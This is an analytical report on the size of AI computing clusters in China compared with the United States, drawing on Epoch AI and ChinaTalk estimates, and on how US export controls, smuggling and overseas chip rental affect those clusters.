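SpaceXAI also built faster. Colossus 2 went from the start of land clearing in February 2025 to 1.1 million H100e in less than 16 months, while VNET's campus took about 20 months to reach 123,000. SpaceXAI had the advantage of an existing building next to the cleared land, and it got power quickly by installing gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi.

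### Projections for 2027 and 2028

Epoch AI projects that Ulanqab will reach 388,000 H100e and 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027, or somewhat later if the newer buildings are delayed. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. By then, several US sites may have more than 2 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have 1,824,000 in early 2027. Its June data also showed Goodnight, a Google site, reaching about 2 million in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion reaching 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

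On those dates, the ratio would fall to about 5 to 1 when Ulanqab's expansion opens, and Hyperion would raise it above 9 to 1 a few months later. The lag would barely change. The largest US site passed 388,000 H100e in December 2025, about 20 months before Ulanqab is due to reach that size.

Projections for US sites can change quickly too. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids, an Iowa site that Meta may use, from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million because it now expected older B300s in place of some of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin cards.

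The projection for Ulanqab may be too high, because it implies the same H100e per megawatt as today, and so probably more Ascend 910Cs. Huawei's newer cards provide fewer H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI assumes that the expansions at Horinger and Wuhu will use mostly Ascend 950s, and the added capacity there comes to about 270 and 380 H100e per megawatt, respectively. If Ulanqab's new buildings used similar cards, the site would reach only about 250,000 to 310,000 H100e. The 950 series may have other strengths, such as memory, that H100e does not measure.

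American sites will get much faster chips than Chinese ones. Based on the revised figures for Cedar Rapids, each Nvidia Rubin has the computing power of about 9 H100s, compared with roughly half an H100 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

The gap in electrical power should narrow. New Carlisle now has 4.7 times as much power as Ulanqab. In 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks by planned size, should have 2,263 MW, 3.2 times the 700 MW expected at Ulanqab. VNET also plans three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036, and one report suggests that Horinger could grow to 50 buildings, although Huawei has not confirmed this.

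### Could a larger Chinese site be missing?

Epoch AI's dataset leaves out more than half of the world's AI computing power. *AI data centers* listed 86 sites in September 2026, and Epoch AI has since expanded the list to 99, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The dataset generally includes only sites that will have at least 100 MW when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States, so many of the missing sites are small and would not change the ranking at the top.

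A Chinese site large enough to halve the gap would need about 250,000 H100e. If it used Ascend 910Cs at Ulanqab's efficiency, it would need about 450 MW and 330,000 cards, more than a third of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026. Hiding its cooling equipment from satellites would be hard, and obtaining that many cards would be harder. A site with imported Nvidia cards would need fewer cards and less power, so it could more plausibly have gone unnoticed.

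Two Chinese clusters in operation are missing from the table. The Sugon 8000, with roughly 17,000 H100e, would rank below Zhangbei. Z.ai's reported one-gigawatt site, whose location is unknown, is the more important omission. Tom's Hardware points out that comparing sites by power draw makes such a site look closer to American ones than it is. Even if it had a full gigawatt of IT power for Ascend 910Cs, it would have about 560,000 H100e, half as much as Colossus 2, and Z.ai has reportedly switched on only part of the site. DeepSeek's planned center in Inner Mongolia could also rival Horinger once Huawei delivers the chips.

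The largest site may also not be the largest training cluster. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational single cluster outside Google, while Epoch AI ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the largest site. They could both be right if New Carlisle did not work as a single cluster. Colossus 2 may not be used as a single cluster either, because SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor. If each company uses a third of the cards, each has at most about 370,000 H100e there, or three times Ulanqab's total.

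Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters is broader but dated. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the database and China had 15%, a ratio of about 5 to 1. These shares include only the clusters Epoch AI had found. Epoch AI rates how likely each cluster is to exist in roughly the reported form, but it anonymizes the Chinese systems in the public version, so outsiders cannot match them to the sites in the table or check the evidence for each one.

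## How have US export controls changed the size of Chinese clusters since 2022?

US export controls have limited the number of fast cards in China more than the number that Chinese companies can use, because until November 2026 those companies could legally rent cards abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The controls also cover the equipment and memory that China needs to make its own cards, which may matter more in the next few years than the bans on finished cards.

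### Which cards Chinese companies could buy

The first rule, of October 7, 2022, restricted chips by their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips, which ended legal sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with links slow enough to comply. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, stopped those sales as well. Nvidia's next card for China was the much slower H20, which it sold until the United States required a license for it in April 2025. The US government agreed to grant licenses that July, but by December the Chinese government was refusing to let H20s in.

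ChinaTalk estimates how many Nvidia cards Chinese companies bought legally in each period:

| Period | Card | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The 2022 rule did little to limit cluster size. A company that owned every H800 in China could have built a cluster nearly as large as today's Ulanqab site. The 2023 rule limited it much more, since matching Ulanqab would take about 820,000 H20s, over half of all those sold.

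### The H200: Washington allows it, Beijing holds it back

In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Officials would now judge applications case by case instead of refusing nearly all of them. The exporter had to certify that China would receive no more than half as many units of a product as US customers did, and an American laboratory had to test the chips first. The government also collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States.

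The policy's critics expected much larger Chinese clusters. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire wrote that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, four large companies could have 750,000 each, enough for data centers nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating at the time. The January rule made sales of that size unlikely because Nvidia would have needed to ship six million H200s in the United States, more than all the AI chips it sold worldwide in 2025.

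In July 2026, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August, China had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US licenses were thought to allow up to 100,000 cards per company, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

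By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) takes these figures from Reuters stories that cite unnamed sources. A company could use 10,000 H200s to build one wanka (10,000-card) cluster with slightly less computing power than the Ascend cluster in Shenzhen. The cards in Hong Kong would be enough for almost five clusters the size of the one in Ulanqab.

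The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. On November 17, interim chief executive Colette Kress reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. If that covered 600,000 cards, each would have cost only $4,000, a small fraction of any plausible price. Nvidia may have booked most of the cards in other quarters or under other customers, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

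Kress also announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping these cards to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. The January policy still appears to be in force, so Nvidia could in principle restart shipments, but Beijing would have to allow the imports.

### China's total supply

In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the total computing power available to Chinese companies from all sources. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

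| Source | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 |

ChinaTalk found legal imports the easiest to count, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power China's models need, also came to about 2.8 million. The total excludes H200s that Chinese companies had ordered legally, because those orders were still pending, but it includes some smuggled H200s.

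The number of smuggled chips is much less certain. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with a median of 140,000 chips and a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range, and got a median of 240,000 H100e. It raised that figure by 30%, to 312,000, after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. There may be other smuggling cases that nobody has discovered.

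An official Chinese figure provides a rough check on ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the speech refers to 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones. The two totals are compatible if the government counts 16-bit operations and includes most smuggled chips.

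### Why the total does not become one giant cluster

The largest Chinese site, Ulanqab, is small mainly because China has less computing power overall. Ulanqab has about 7% of the computing power that ChinaTalk counts inside China. Colossus 2 has about the same share of the American total, assuming that the United States had three-quarters of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates for the whole world. Its share may be lower, since the total has grown since that estimate.

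Still, Chinese companies would find it harder to combine their cards. ChinaTalk's count includes cards from ten Chinese designers as well as Nvidia and AMD. When cards of different speeds share a training run, the fast ones have to wait unless engineers give the slow ones less work, and code written for Nvidia's software must be changed to run on Huawei's. The domestic supply was also split among dozens of developers, according to Epoch AI in July 2025, with a substantial portion reserved for serving users. ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve users with Huawei cards and keep their Nvidia cards for training.

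### What limits domestic chips

In 2025, SemiAnalysis, whose estimate McGuire cites, expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips that year, even though it could have as many as 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside the dies to supply them with data. The United States had restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. In a later study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026.

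Foreign parts made much of this possible. According to a teardown, the Ascend 910C contains dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Each 910C uses two dies and each 910B uses one, so that would be enough for all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026 and all the 910Bs in ChinaTalk's count. Ulanqab and Horinger may therefore consist largely of chips that Huawei designed but could not have made from Chinese parts.

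Chinese companies also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 rule. Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026, and its estimate of this year's production shows how much Huawei still needs them:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
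| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM come to about 125,000 H100e, roughly the computing power of Ulanqab. DeepSeek's planned site would need half of all the 950DTs in the table. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, slightly less than Colossus 2 has now and about 1% of what Nvidia will produce that year.

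Export controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's comparable chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei reduced each die from about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. As a result, the newer chip does less arithmetic than the older one.

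Software has been a serious obstacle to training on Chinese chips, but the problem is shrinking. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend cards, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Meituan has since completed the much larger LongCat-2.0 run on Chinese cards. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could improve faster as more developers use it and report problems.

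### Clusters outside China

The largest part of ChinaTalk's total is outside China. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company could rent Nvidia's best cards in another company's data center in Malaysia, even though it could not buy them for its own data center there.

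ByteDance is the main example of a Chinese company renting computing power abroad. ChinaTalk considers a ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, the largest uncertainty in its estimate of rented computing power. It also cites a Wall Street Journal story about ByteDance working with Nvidia through a company called Aolani Cloud, and includes projects by Tencent and Alibaba across Southeast Asia.

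The largest cluster that a Chinese company can train on may well be a rented one overseas. About 49,000 Nvidia B200s would match Ulanqab's computing power, only 12% of ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented chips. Even a somewhat smaller overseas cluster could be better for training, because Nvidia's software wastes less of each card's speed. But ChinaTalk doesn't give the size of the Johor cluster, so this is only a reasonable guess.

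Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. An export lawyer cited in the article thinks the training may have happened in data centers abroad. The article doesn't describe the signs, and Meituan's model is an exception if it counts as leading.

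ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that distance doesn't prevent this and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader is right about distance, at least for a run at one site. The chips exchange data constantly, but they are all in the same place, and engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and receive results. The training text has to be sent only once. At about four bytes per token, the 35 trillion tokens used for LongCat-2.0 would take up 140 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could transfer in a day and a half. Latency would be a problem only if a company tried to combine several distant sites in one run.

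The data rules probably affect pre-training less than training on users' conversations. Much of the text for pre-training comes from the public internet, but a company that wants to improve a model with its Chinese users' conversations may have to do that in China.

In November 2026, the United States restricted renting as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as preventing companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the center will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million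 units of "total processing performance." That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Four of Nvidia's 72-card racks come close to that limit, so any cluster big enough to train a leading model is far above it. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the cards over several sites, because the rule treats data centers that work together as one. Centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The overseas clusters can therefore still be running for Chinese customers in December 2026, but whether they can continue after the deadline depends on how many licenses the bureau grants.

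The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies based in the United States are exempt. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. US authorities suspect it of diverting some chips to China, and Singapore has investigated whether it made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. If the suspicion is correct, some chips that appear to be rented abroad have actually been smuggled into China.

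The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, expects the new rules to reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. At about $40,000 per B300, that would buy 1.1 to 1.6 million cards, or around 3 to 4 million H100e. Part of the money would have gone to networking equipment, and some of the customers may not be Chinese. Even so, the forecast suggests that without the rules, Chinese companies could have rented much more computing power in 2027 than ChinaTalk counted in April 2026.

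### Do the controls keep Chinese clusters small?

McGuire's "aggressive" scenario assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and two million in 2026. Even then, Huawei would still have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate of just under 4% for 2026 supports his figure, though Huawei's 2025 output turned out to be as high as he had assumed in that scenario.

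Nvidia's sales before the controls, when it earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, also give his case some support. The same share of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 would be about 5 million, more than ChinaTalk's highest estimate of the total Chinese companies had in April. They might not have bought that much. American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones do. McGuire attributes the difference mainly to the chip shortage, but Chinese companies may also have less money to spend or expect lower returns.

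Others argue that the controls help Huawei by giving it customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market a disservice to the United States. He said Nvidia's share there fell from 90% before the controls to 50% by May 2025. Huawei's output has grown quickly, and its software improves as Chinese developers have to use it. But Huawei might have grown large without the controls, since Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry anyway.

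The controls may only make large clusters more expensive. In 2025, Epoch AI concluded that they did not prevent Chinese developers from training leading models but made it much more costly. At Epoch AI's approximate prices, computing power equivalent to one H100 costs about $16,000 with B300s and $38,000 with Ascend 950DTs. The cards for a Chinese cluster as powerful as Colossus 2 would therefore cost about $43 billion instead of $18 billion.

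A rich company or a government could pay that, but it couldn't get the cards, because the cluster would need 2.1 million 950DTs, nearly seven times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. McGuire therefore has the better argument about the very largest clusters, at least until Chinese memory production catches up. But the controls mostly raise the cost of a run on the scale of LongCat-2.0, which needed 50,000 older cards.

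After Beijing refused to import H20s, Washington offered better chips, and Beijing held most of those back too. This weakens McGuire's view that the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the Chinese government would rather create demand for domestic chips than keep relying on Nvidia's. If he is right, looser American rules would do little to enlarge clusters in mainland China, even though Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips.
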